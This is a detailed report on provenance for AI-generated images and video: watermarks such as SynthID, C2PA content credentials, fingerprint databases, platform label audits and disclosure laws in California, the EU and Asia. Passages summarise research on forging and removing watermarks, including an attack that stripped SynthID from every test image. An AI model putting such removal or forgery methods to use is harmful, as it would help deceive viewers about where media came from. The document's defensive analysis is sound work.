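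The encoder learned this protection as a tendency in training, so it is not mathematically guaranteed. It also does nothing against someone who can run the real encoder on the protest photograph. The encoders that Bulychev and colleagues used as attack tools work on any picture, including real photographs, and the researchers could nearly always read the new message afterwards. Whoever marks a picture last can therefore appear to be its source. Keeping the encoder private does not help if the company offers an AI editing tool that marks its output, because a trivial edit puts a genuine watermark on a real photograph, as in a reversal attack.

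Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check to make forgery harder. A company would store a fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint. A forged watermark on a photograph that had never passed through the company's systems would fail this check. The method requires a very large database, and false matches become more common as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep fingerprints only for a limited time, after which a picture with a genuine watermark would no longer have a match.

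#### Public-key watermarks

A more fundamental solution would be to hide a digital signature in the picture. Publishing the detector would not then help forgers, because it would contain only the public key, which cannot produce signatures. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 scheme that does this for text.

Digital signatures are difficult to put in image watermarks. A common type takes 512 bits, more than most image watermarks can hold, and software has to recover every bit to verify it. The service also has to decide what to sign. If it signs an exact hash of the picture, compressing the picture breaks the match. If it signs something unrelated to the picture, an attacker can copy the whole signature to another picture. Signing a fingerprint that tolerates small changes avoids both problems, but an attacker could then search for a different picture with the same fingerprint, or alter one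 until it matches.

Public-key designs do not prevent removal either. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers watermarks with public detectors as well as secret ones, and anyone who can check a signature can tell when they have damaged it. Gowal and colleagues expect that if a company releases its watermarking models openly, removal will be so easy that forgery becomes the more important threat to defend against. They say messages derived from private keys matter more in that case.

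### Making attacks expensive

Google aims to make attacks require a lot of resources, because perfect security is impossible. Gowal and colleagues want large-scale attacks to be computationally infeasible for people without access to the models. They test SynthID against attackers with more access than they expect in practice, reasoning that a system that resists them should also resist weaker ones.

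The attacks may not require much computing. One older attack in the comparison by Cao and colleagues took more than 700 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which would make it impractical for millions of pictures. But a faster version of MarkNull trains a separate network in advance and then needs only half a second per image, and about as much memory as many home graphics cards have. It removed SynthID from all 20 test images. If larger tests confirm that result, anyone with the trained network will be able to remove the watermark from a picture with very little computing.

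Skill may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing power, but only until someone packages the attack in a program that anyone can use. Google can update its detector, which might then find weaker traces of a watermark, but not a signal that an attack has completely erased.

The effort needed to remove a watermark also deters some people more than others. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still make cheating and misinformation less convenient, and can help AI companies keep synthetic content out of their training data. Most people who share a synthetic picture have no reason to attack its watermark, and some who would like to remove it will not bother. But someone who needs a single convincing picture for a fraud or an election campaign can justify spending hours on removing the watermark.

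## Joining credentials to watermarks

When a platform drops the manifest from the photojournalist's protest picture, nobody is attacking the picture, so a watermark in it would probably survive. C2PA therefore lets a producer use a watermark to help a checker find a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA calls this link a soft binding. Unlike the hard binding, it does not tie the manifest to the exact bytes of a file. A fingerprint can also serve as a soft binding.

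### Storing and recovering a manifest

Suppose the newspaper prepares the protest picture by following the steps in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*. Its software first embeds a watermark that holds a short identifier and indicates where to find the manifest. It then computes a fingerprint of the marked picture, writes the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest, and signs the manifest. Finally, it puts the manifest in the file and stores a copy in a manifest repository, an online database that other software can search.

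The watermark has to be added first because adding it later would break the credential's hash. The watermark can also change the image's fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that for 62% of images, watermarking changed the ISCC, an open standard fingerprint, so much that it no longer matched the original's.

A reader later finds the picture on social media without its manifest. The reader's browser extension decodes the identifier, fetches the manifest from the repository, checks the signature and compares the manifest with the picture.

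This lookup needs every bit of the identifier to be correct, whereas a test for a known message tolerates some errors. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Pixel Seal at a reduced strength and compressed the marked images as ordinary JPEGs. The decoder read 98.8% of bits correctly and every image passed the test for a known message, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of images. TrustMark, which includes an error-correcting code, returned the exact identifier for every image at its default strength.

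Identifiers also have to be long enough. The TrustMark identifier has 61 bits in the version tested, which allows more than two quintillion values, so a false reading from an unmarked picture would almost never lead to a manifest. AudioSeal's has 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values, so a repository with more recordings than that would have to give some of them the same identifier.

The checker must also know which decoder to use. C2PA's list of approved soft bindings had 53 entries in September 2026, of which 44 were watermarks. *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, describes a solution demonstrated by Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc. A second watermark, which anyone can read with open-source code, indicates whose watermark holds the identifier, and the browser then loads the right decoder. An attacker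 can read the second watermark too, and knowing which scheme holds the identifier makes that watermark easier to remove.

Some producers may not want a copy of the manifest online, which may leave those with the most reason for privacy least protected against stripping. The Content Authenticity Initiative gives the example of a photojournalist who, for privacy, stores nothing on any server and relies on careful handling between the camera and the publisher. An early version of C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends making soft bindings opt-in and telling creators about the trade-offs of repositories.

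### When the exact hash no longer matches

Recovering the manifest restores only part of what the newspaper's credential established. The signature on the recovered manifest is valid, but the hash of the copy does not match because the platform recompressed the picture. The viewer learns that the newspaper signed a manifest for a picture that carried this watermark. They cannot tell whether the mismatch came from compression or tampering, because either would change the hash and the watermark could survive either.

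In the Content Authenticity Initiative's procedure, the checker compares the copy's fingerprint with the one in the manifest and accepts the manifest if they are close enough. This can catch a watermark copied to an unrelated picture. But Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, so they give a recovered manifest low confidence when the hash fails. C2PA's rules also forbid using a soft binding as a hard binding.

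If the manifest contains a thumbnail of the signed picture, the viewer can compare the thumbnail with the copy. This could expose a large edit, but perhaps not a change too small to see at that size.

A recovered manifest gives the same assurance as an attached one only if the picture data it protects is unchanged. Resizing, recompression and screenshots all change that data, so the combined design is much better at recovering a picture's history than at proving that a particular copy is intact.

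### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues considered what a checker might find if a company used all three methods and linked them through its databases. They assumed that the company generated and signed the media in a secure cloud service. Each method could succeed, fail or be unavailable, and a recovered manifest could match the file, fail to match it or be missing from the repository. They listed 60 combinations of results but did not claim that the list was exhaustive.

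The table shows six typical outcomes. "Not needed" means that an earlier check has already settled the result.

| Manifest in the file | Manifest found through watermark | Manifest found through fingerprint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches | Not needed | Not needed | High |
| None | Hash matches | Not needed | High |
| Hash does not match | Hash matches | Not needed | High |
| None | Hash does not match | Hash does not match | Low |
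| None | No watermark detected | Hash does not match | Lowest |
| None | No watermark detected | No fingerprint match | Cannot be asserted |

Twenty of the 60 combinations give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that its record is unchanged. All 20 end in a hash match. In 16, the manifest in the file matches, whatever the other methods return. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. Two of those four are cases where the file has no attached manifest, and in the other two the attached manifest fails, for example because an attacker replaced it.

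These counts are not probabilities. A third of the combinations give high confidence, but that doesn't mean a third of real files would.

#### What the public would see

Young and colleagues recommend that public checkers consider showing only high-confidence results. They worry that people would trust lower-confidence results too much, which would make reversal attacks more effective. If a checker does show lower-confidence results, they want it to distinguish them clearly. They would give forensic investigators access to these results, and they accept that journalists and human rights groups may also need access, because both usually weigh a result alongside other evidence.

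Following Microsoft's recommendation would hide some of the most useful results. In one of C2PA's examples, a designer uses an AI tool to illustrate a novel with a picture of a flood destroying a monument. Someone posts a screenshot of it as news. A reader's browser finds the watermark, retrieves the manifest and flags the picture as AI-generated. But a screenshot cannot match the original file's hash, so a checker that followed the recommendation would show the reader nothing.

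The case for hiding weak results is stronger when a record would make a picture more credible. If a checker attaches a newspaper's record to an altered copy, the forger benefits from the newspaper's reputation. A failed hash matters less for an AI disclosure, because an altered copy of a synthetic picture is still synthetic. The main risk with AI disclosures is a forged watermark on a real photograph, which a fingerprint check could often catch. A checker could reasonably show the flood picture's AI record with a warning that the copy has changed, while being stricter about records that support a photograph's authenticity.

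Young and colleagues also expect their advice to need revision. As credentials become common, people may distrust anything without one, including genuine footage of human rights abuses. They suggest that checkers might then need to tell viewers explicitly when they cannot establish provenance.

### When the two marks disagree

In Microsoft's procedure, the checker doesn't read the watermark if the attached manifest validates. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a checker could miss a contradiction between the two. Suppose someone generates a picture with a tool that adds a watermark, opens it in an editing program that supports C2PA, makes a small change and exports it. The new manifest may record only a human edit. Its signature and hash are valid, even though the watermark in the same file identifies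 the picture as AI-generated.

The researchers made 500 images with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal. They signed one set with a manifest that disclosed the use of AI and another with a manifest that recorded only an edit by a program called "PhotoEditor". They say the two manifests differ by one omitted field, although the second also has a different recorded action and program name.

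They then submitted the same image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site twice, once with each manifest. The site reported an AI-generated image the first time and a human edit the second, because it read the manifest and did not check for the watermark. It also warned that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. An editing program with a trusted certificate would not trigger that warning.

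Their proposed cross-check reads both marks and reports a contradiction if the watermark discloses AI use but a valid manifest does not. They tested it on 3,500 files, made up of seven versions of each of the 500 images. They had compressed, cropped or put some versions through a simulated screenshot before signing. The check classified every file correctly.

This perfect score was to be expected because the researchers knew the watermark's message, and their alterations left at least 90% of its bits readable when the check needed only 75%. They included no signed photographs without a watermark, so they did not measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's work. The experiment is still good evidence that the contradiction can occur and that a checker with access to both marks can find it.

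Nemecek and colleagues' term for such a file, "authenticated fake", is too strong as a general label. The hash covers the pixels, so the watermark must already have been in the picture when the last signer signed it. That signer may have lied, or may not have known where the picture came from. Somebody could even have added an AI watermark to a real photograph before signing it again. It would be safer for a checker to report that the records conflict and show both.

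Honest editing can also produce two different manifests. If the newspaper crops its watermarked photograph and signs the result, the attached manifest describes the cropped version, while the watermark still leads to the manifest for the full one. Microsoft's 60 combinations do not include this case, where the attached manifest matches the file but the one found through the watermark does not. C2PA suggests comparing the two manifests. They are consistent if the newer one lists the older picture as an ingredient. If it instead describes the picture as new work by someone else, the viewer has reason to suspect theft or deception.

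Nemecek and colleagues also suggest requiring editing programs to look for watermarks before they sign. This would catch the problem earlier, but every program would need access to the relevant detectors, and companies keep some of these private for security. If the watermark has not survived, neither the editing program nor a later cross-check can find a contradiction.

### Fingerprints as a third layer

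The combined design uses fingerprints in two ways. The checker can compare the picture with the fingerprint in a recovered manifest to confirm that the watermark led to the right record. If there is no readable watermark, the checker can instead search a database of fingerprints, which is much more prone to error than checking against a single one.

In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) tested the single comparison on 1,000 watermarked photographs, simulating 2,000 attacks in which one picture received another's identifier. They set each fingerprint's threshold loosely enough to accept all the ordinary edited copies in the test. The weakest fingerprint, from a general image classifier, rejected 20.9% of the attacks, while SSCD, which was trained to detect copies, rejected them all. The test paired pictures at random and did not include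 attackers who try to make one picture's fingerprint resemble another's.

Publishing the fingerprint in the manifest could help an attacker do that. Awan and Collomosse propose keeping it secret. The signer, or a service acting for the signer, would instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the two fingerprints are close enough without revealing the stored one. Producing a proof took about two to six seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a fraction of a second.

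#### Why larger databases cause more false matches

A database search compares the picture with every entry, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If the database holds *N* fingerprints and an unrelated pair matches with average probability *p*, the expected number of false matches per search is

- *N* × *p*

Kazempourradi and colleagues used a database of 98,985 images and set *p*, the chance that an unregistered picture falsely matches any given image in the database, at one in ten million. Searches for unregistered pictures would then produce about one false match in every 100 searches. With a billion images and the same *p*, each search would produce about 100 false matches. To get back to one in 100 searches, *p* would have to fall to one in 100 billion.

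A stricter threshold also misses more true copies, and with a short fingerprint, even the strictest threshold may allow too many false matches. At a limit of one false match per 100 million comparisons, two of the 64-bit fingerprints could not identify any copies, because even requiring an exact match produced false matches too often.

Longer fingerprints can find more altered copies but take more storage. At one false match per ten million comparisons, the best image fingerprint whose licence allows commercial use found 65.0% of altered copies, against 49.5% for PDQ, a fingerprint from Meta. It takes 3,072 bytes per image, compared with 32 for PDQ, so a billion images need about three terabytes instead of 32 gigabytes. One video method needed about 263 kilobytes for each five-second clip. A company that wants people to review possible matches also has to store thumbnails or originals.

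Human review is hard to avoid because many false matches are nearly identical pictures. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, most false matches came from similar photographs in a product catalogue. Two photojournalists standing side by side at the protest could also take pictures similar enough to be falsely matched. For these reasons, Young and colleagues do not think fingerprints can provide high confidence, but they value them as leads for investigators.

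Using fingerprints alongside watermarks is still worthwhile because the two often fail on different copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues identified 69% of one set of altered images with at least one of the two methods. Some of the alterations were severe, such as pasting the image into another photograph.

### What an attacker can still do

The combined design makes careless forgery harder. If someone replaces the newspaper's manifest but leaves its watermark in place, the watermark still leads to the original record. If someone copies only the watermark to another picture, that picture will probably fail the fingerprint check. A more careful attacker can replace both marks. In C2PA's example, the attacker removes the manifest from a journalist's recording, makes its watermark unreadable, embeds a new one and registers a false manifest for it. The recording, watermark and manifest are then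 consistent with each other, and the listener's only clue is that the manifest has the attacker's signature instead of the journalist's.

An attacker can also delete the manifest and remove the watermark without replacing either, using the redrawing methods that defeat many watermarks. The redrawn picture has to look much like the original to be useful, so a fingerprint search might still link the two if the original was registered. A person would then need to review the possible match.

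Combining credentials with watermarks does not help content that nobody marked or registered. In the earlier invented example, producers signed 40% of news photographs and viewers found a credential on 20%. If watermarks made it possible to recover four fifths of the lost manifests, that share would rise to 36%, though many of the recovered manifests would fail the hash check. The 60% of photographs that were never signed would still have no record to recover.

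## How much content is marked, and how much stays marked

A mark helps a viewer only if a producer adds it, editing programs and platforms preserve it, a platform or checker reads it and shows the result, and the viewer looks at that result. Companies publish very large totals for the content they mark, and journalists have tested what platforms do with marks. Most of the company totals come without a count of unmarked items, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of content is marked.

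### Marks from AI generators

The largest totals are Google's own counts for SynthID. Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Google had watermarked more than 10 billion images and video frames. By 19 May 2026, the total was above 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Google put the total at more than 180 billion in October 2026.

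These totals may not all count the same thing. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second is one video but 240 frames. The latest total appears as "images and videos" in the gen-ai.news headline and as "pieces of content" in the article itself. If the later totals count whole videos rather than frames, an eighteenfold rise in one year understates the growth. Taken at face value, the last two totals mean that Google and its partners marked about 570 million items a day between May and October.

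A user who asks for eight versions of a picture and posts one adds eight to the total, so the figure doesn't measure how many watermarked pictures reach other people. It also can't give the share of synthetic pictures that have a watermark, because nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers.

SynthID's adoption by other companies may increase coverage more than Google's own growth. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as users of the watermark. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple should follow "soon". When only Google used SynthID, anyone could avoid it by switching to ChatGPT. That no longer works, but many other generators still don't use the watermark.

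A company that supports a standard may not follow it in all its products. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 its meta.ai site did not seem to add content credentials to the images and videos it generated, according to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit by the online publication Indicator. OpenAI said in 2025 that it added credentials to every video from Sora, its video generator. But The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark.

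Visible marks have become less common at the source. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, though the SynthID signal remains, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). Once the visible watermark is removed, a viewer can't tell that a picture is marked unless a platform labels it or the viewer runs a detector.

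#### Open-weight models

*The Stable Signature* pointed out in 2023 that a user of the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling a single line of the public code. The paper proposed building the watermark into the model's parameters, which makes it harder to undo, but a user with the parameters can still do so by retraining them.

Download counts would not show how many unmarked pictures open-weight models produce, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes a million pictures with the same file. The SynthID totals would be the same whether these models produce a small or a large share of synthetic pictures.

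### Cameras and phones

Lists of supported cameras are a poor guide to how many photographs have a credential. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* names the Google Pixel 10, Nikon Z6 III and Canon EOS R1 as newer models that implement C2PA. The Pixel signs every picture automatically, but Nikon's signing service for the Z6 III was still suspended in August 2026.

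C2PA's list of conforming products is also a poor measure of how much content is marked, because it counts products regardless of sales and includes software as well as cameras. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of news photographers own a supporting camera and a quarter of those have signing switched on. If all photographers take the same number of pictures, 5% of news photographs have a credential when they leave the camera. A newspaper's announcement that it had bought such cameras for a fifth of its photographers would suggest a much higher share.

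None of these figures measures the share of pictures on news sites, or on the open web, that have a credential. To estimate that share, researchers would need to run a validator on a random sample of published files. They would have to take the files as readers receive them, because a site's publishing system may resize a signed photograph and drop its manifest. Such a sample would measure coverage and survival together, whereas one from a newspaper's archive would measure only coverage.

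### Between the generator and the upload

A credential can disappear before a platform receives the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which a Sora video kept its credential when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". Both are ordinary ways to save a video, and the person who saved the second file would see nothing wrong with it.

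Another user got a different result. According to *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, videos downloaded from Sora had a credential only if they were downloaded without the visible watermark. The two tests may have used different accounts or versions of the site. Either way, OpenAI's statement that all Sora videos had credentials was too broad, because some downloaded files had none.

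Indicator found the same weakness while preparing a guide to platform labels. Saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services rely on, and so did cropping it. The tester used no special tools. A robust watermark should survive both steps, but that helps viewers only if the platform checks for it.

### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a content credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube labeled the video, and viewers had to open the description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content". A test of one clip can't measure how often a platform strips credentials, but the same result on all eight suggests that stripping was part of normal processing.

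A platform can also read a credential, discard it and still show a label, or preserve the credential without displaying its contents. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Young and colleagues want platforms to both preserve and display credentials, by showing validated ones by default and letting users download the full manifest. Microsoft, which published their study and owns LinkedIn, made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations, according to The Decoder.

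#### Two audits of labels

In a larger test of labels in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

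Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved, and that Google had become more consistent about adding credentials.

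The result for each picture depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, explains some of this variation. Meta AI recorded its images' origin in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram recognised the field in some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both put the same information in a C2PA manifest, but Pinterest detected it only in OpenAI's files.

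Such failures are technically easier to fix than attacks on watermarks, because nobody had tried to hide anything and the declaration was in a published format. Two companies can both support a standard and still fail to understand each other's files. A company may miss this problem if it tests only files from its own generator, so independent audits are useful.

Both audits probably give a more favourable picture than a random sample of synthetic posts would. The auditors used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and they made no serious attempt to evade detection. A sample of all realistic AI pictures would include some from generators that add no mark. The auditors also posted test files rather than content people had chosen to share, so the mix of tools and editing steps may differ from ordinary use, which could bias the results in either direction.

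#### Labels that depend on the uploader

TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide from the marketing company Make Influence. That total combines credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators applied themselves, so it is not a count of surviving marks. To calculate the share of AI videos it labelled, TikTok would also need to know how many it missed.

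Uploaders seem to rarely disclose AI media in advertising. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. It flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media and found a disclosure on only two (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The detector may have flagged some genuine pictures, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of perhaps 34,000 genuine files, that would account for only about 340 of the 3,379 and hardly change the conclusion.

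Under a stricter policy that Meta announced on 2 December 2026, users of Instagram and Facebook must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled posts that it finds. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Meta will also stop recommending accounts to new users if they repeatedly break the rule. Obvious fantasy and minimally edited pictures are exempt.

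The policy gives honest creators a strong reason to disclose, because a label hurts them less than losing reach. Meta still has to detect the posts that other creators don't disclose. If Instagram misses most pictures from known generators, as it did in March, those creators may face little risk. A third audit would show whether detection has improved along with the rules.

### Who checks

Without a label, a viewer has to suspect a file and take it to a checker. Google made checking easier on 7 October 2026, when it opened its SynthID Detector website to the public. Selected journalists and researchers had been testing the site since 2025. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to find content from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

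Users sign in and upload an image, video or audio file in any of 20 formats. The site reports whether it found a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments have one. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checks. It deletes the upload after returning a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, according to Rijo.

The site recognises only SynthID watermarks, and its front page says it is "not a general AI detector". Google's help text says that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, and that the detector can, very rarely, report a watermark in content that never had one. Google advises users to upload the best-quality copy they can find, but some will have only a screenshot from a group chat.

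Google says people make a million SynthID verification requests a day across its products. That is about one request for every 570 items that Google and its partners watermark daily. Even if every request concerned a different, newly watermarked item, people would check less than 0.2% of new watermarked items, and many requests will concern old files or files with no watermark. Checking by hand can help a reporter with a suspicious video, but it can't replace labels in the feed.

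In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies whose estimated traffic exceeded the threshold in California's law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one detector correctly identified every test image from its own company's generator.

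A viewer who doesn't know which generator made a picture might therefore have to visit six websites, and still couldn't tell whether it came from one of the other seven companies' products. Shared watermarks such as SynthID reduce the number of websites to visit.

### From a thousand pictures to ninety

The losses multiply. The next table follows 1,000 realistic synthetic pictures on a social platform, using invented shares at each stage.

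| Stage | Share that passes | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a synthetic picture | – | 1,000 |
| The generator added a mark | 80% | 800 |
| The mark is still readable at upload | 75% | 600 |
| The platform reads it and shows a label | 50% | 300 |
| The viewer notices the label | 30% | 90 |

Generators marked 80% of the 1,000 pictures in this example, but the viewer notices a label on only 9%. If every generator added a mark and nothing else changed, the viewer would notice about 113 labels instead of 90. If the platform instead labelled every readable mark, the viewer would notice 180. Better display doesn't help with the 200 pictures that never had a mark, but in this example it would add far more noticed labels than marking those pictures would.

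The audits roughly measure the second and third losses together, because the testers used tools that were supposed to mark their output. In the example, 300 of 800 marked pictures (37.5%) get a label, between Instagram's 14% and the 67% of LinkedIn and Pinterest. On any of these platforms, a generator company's coverage figure would be a very poor estimate of the share of AI pictures with visible labels.

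### California's duties

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered generators, and a 2025 amendment added platforms and device makers. Another amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and changed several of the generators' duties. The table gives the main duties and dates.

| Who | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it |
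| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and avoid stripping it |
| Sites that offer models for download | 1 January 2027 | Do not knowingly offer a generator that omits the disclosure |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028 | Mark what new devices capture, by default |

#### Generators

The hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A provider can put this information in the file or link to a permanent website that holds it. Linking suits watermarks because they can hold only a little data.

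Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the duties now cover small providers too. SB 1000 also ended the requirement to offer users a visible label. An AI tool need not mark a picture after a minor modification such as cropping, resizing or changing the colour, so fewer real photographs should get an AI mark for trivial reasons.

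The California AI Transparency Act requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that SB 1000 extended to tampering. A content credential alone would be unlikely to meet this standard, and a robust watermark comes closer but still doesn't meet it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the law doesn't name C2PA or prescribe any other technique.

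The statute requires providers to comply only as far as technically feasible, so much depends on what that phrase means. A provider could argue that no available watermark resists every attack and that it used a good one. The opposing argument is that feasibility should mean the best protection on the market, not the cheapest watermark that survives compression. The statute's wording doesn't settle how far cost or image quality may count in deciding what is feasible.

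#### Platforms

The platform rules cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. From 2027, these platforms must tell users whether provenance data is available and, where applicable, which AI system or device made the content. They must also let users inspect the data, and they may not knowingly strip it if keeping it is technically feasible. Platforms that still treat credentials as they did in the Post's test will probably break this rule.

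Keeping the old manifest on a resized copy would make the credential invalid. The California Legislature lets platforms instead show the provenance information in their own interface, link to it elsewhere, or let users download a version with the data attached.

The duty to detect covers data that follows specifications from an established standards body. C2PA manifests fit that description well. A company's private watermark, such as SynthID, may not, so a platform that ignored it might still comply. If a picture arrives without its manifest, the watermark may be the only mark left, and the law may not require the platform to look for it.

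#### Devices and enforcement

The 2028 rule covers devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from that year. These devices must record the manufacturer, the device and the time of capture by default, as far as technically feasible. Older cameras and phones are exempt, so coverage would rise only as people replaced them. If people replaced a quarter of all devices each year with compliant ones, about half the devices in use would mark their pictures after two years.

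The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform found in violation for a full year on one count would owe about $1.8 million, which is small for a company such as Meta. Only public officials can sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If they bring few cases, companies may care more about public audits than about the penalties.

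California has also prohibited others from deleting digital watermarks, in a measure signed on 30 September, according to the Governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Washington plans requirements similar to California's from January 2027, and Gonzalez expects Oregon and New York to follow.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form that makes them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Under a separate duty, organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The EU's marking duty is broader than California's because it covers text, and harder to meet because paraphrasing easily weakens text watermarks.

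The EU's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. All providers offering their products in the EU must make their output detectable by 2 December 2026, according to Indicator, apparently after a transition period for generators already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to The Decoder. For a large company, that is a far greater threat than California's daily penalty.

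A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how providers can comply. The section on marking had 82 signatories in August 2026, and they agreed to build a detector. The chairs of the group that worked on it described the European rules as aligned with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), so providers can probably use one marking system in both places.

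The two laws differ more in what they require after generation. Article 50 places duties on those who provide or use AI systems, but it does not require a social network to preserve a mark or show it to viewers. A platform in Europe could therefore discard a credential even if the generator had complied fully. California's 2027 rules may also help European users if platforms find it simpler to process files the same way everywhere.

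### China, India and South Korea

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required generators to add hidden labels to file metadata, and visible labels to content that might mislead the public. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when it marks content as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but a platform finds other signs of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output.

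That last duty partly compensates for stripping, but it relies on detectors that can also flag genuine pictures. A label that a viewer sees in China may therefore be based on either a recorded declaration or a platform's guess, and the measures require different wording for each.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or a similar provenance record, as far as technically feasible. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label the output of generative AI, with clearer notice for content that people could mistake for reality.

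### Producers beyond the laws' reach

These laws work best on companies with a known address and a product to protect. A person who already has an open-weight model on a home computer can keep using it whatever download sites do in 2027. California's rule for those sites also applies only when they knowingly offer a generator that omits the disclosure. A model might add the mark when it is downloaded but stop doing so after a user changes one line of code.

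If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosure, SB 1000 gives the provider 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the disclosure or stop using the system. But the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, and it can't notify an anonymous user.

The EU's AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50, so the publisher of an open-weight generator can still have a duty to mark its output. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, such as someone who runs a modified model for a private prank. A fraudster may be covered but has little reason to comply.

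Honest producers may also leave their content unmarked. A photojournalist may work for another ten years with a camera that cannot sign its images, and no rule requires a newspaper to add credentials to its archive. Witnesses to police violence may turn credentials off because they fear being traced. Their genuine pictures will circulate unmarked alongside fraudsters' synthetic ones.

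## What a missing mark can tell a viewer

A viewer who finds no mark on a picture of a flooded street could infer that it may be fake, because some real photographs have content credentials, or that it may be real, because many AI pictures have watermarks. Both are absence signals, meaning inferences about content based on a checker finding no mark. Their strength depends on how often genuine and fake pictures reach viewers with a mark.

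### No credential, so perhaps fake

Let *h* be the share of authentic items that reach the viewer with a valid credential, and *f* the share of deceptive items that do. Before checking, the viewer has some estimate of the odds that the item is deceptive. By Bayes' theorem, finding no credential changes those odds as follows:

- odds of deception afterwards = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)

The fraction compares how often deceptive and authentic items arrive without a credential. Suppose 5% of items are deceptive (odds of 1 to 19) and deceivers never get a valid credential, so *f* is 0.

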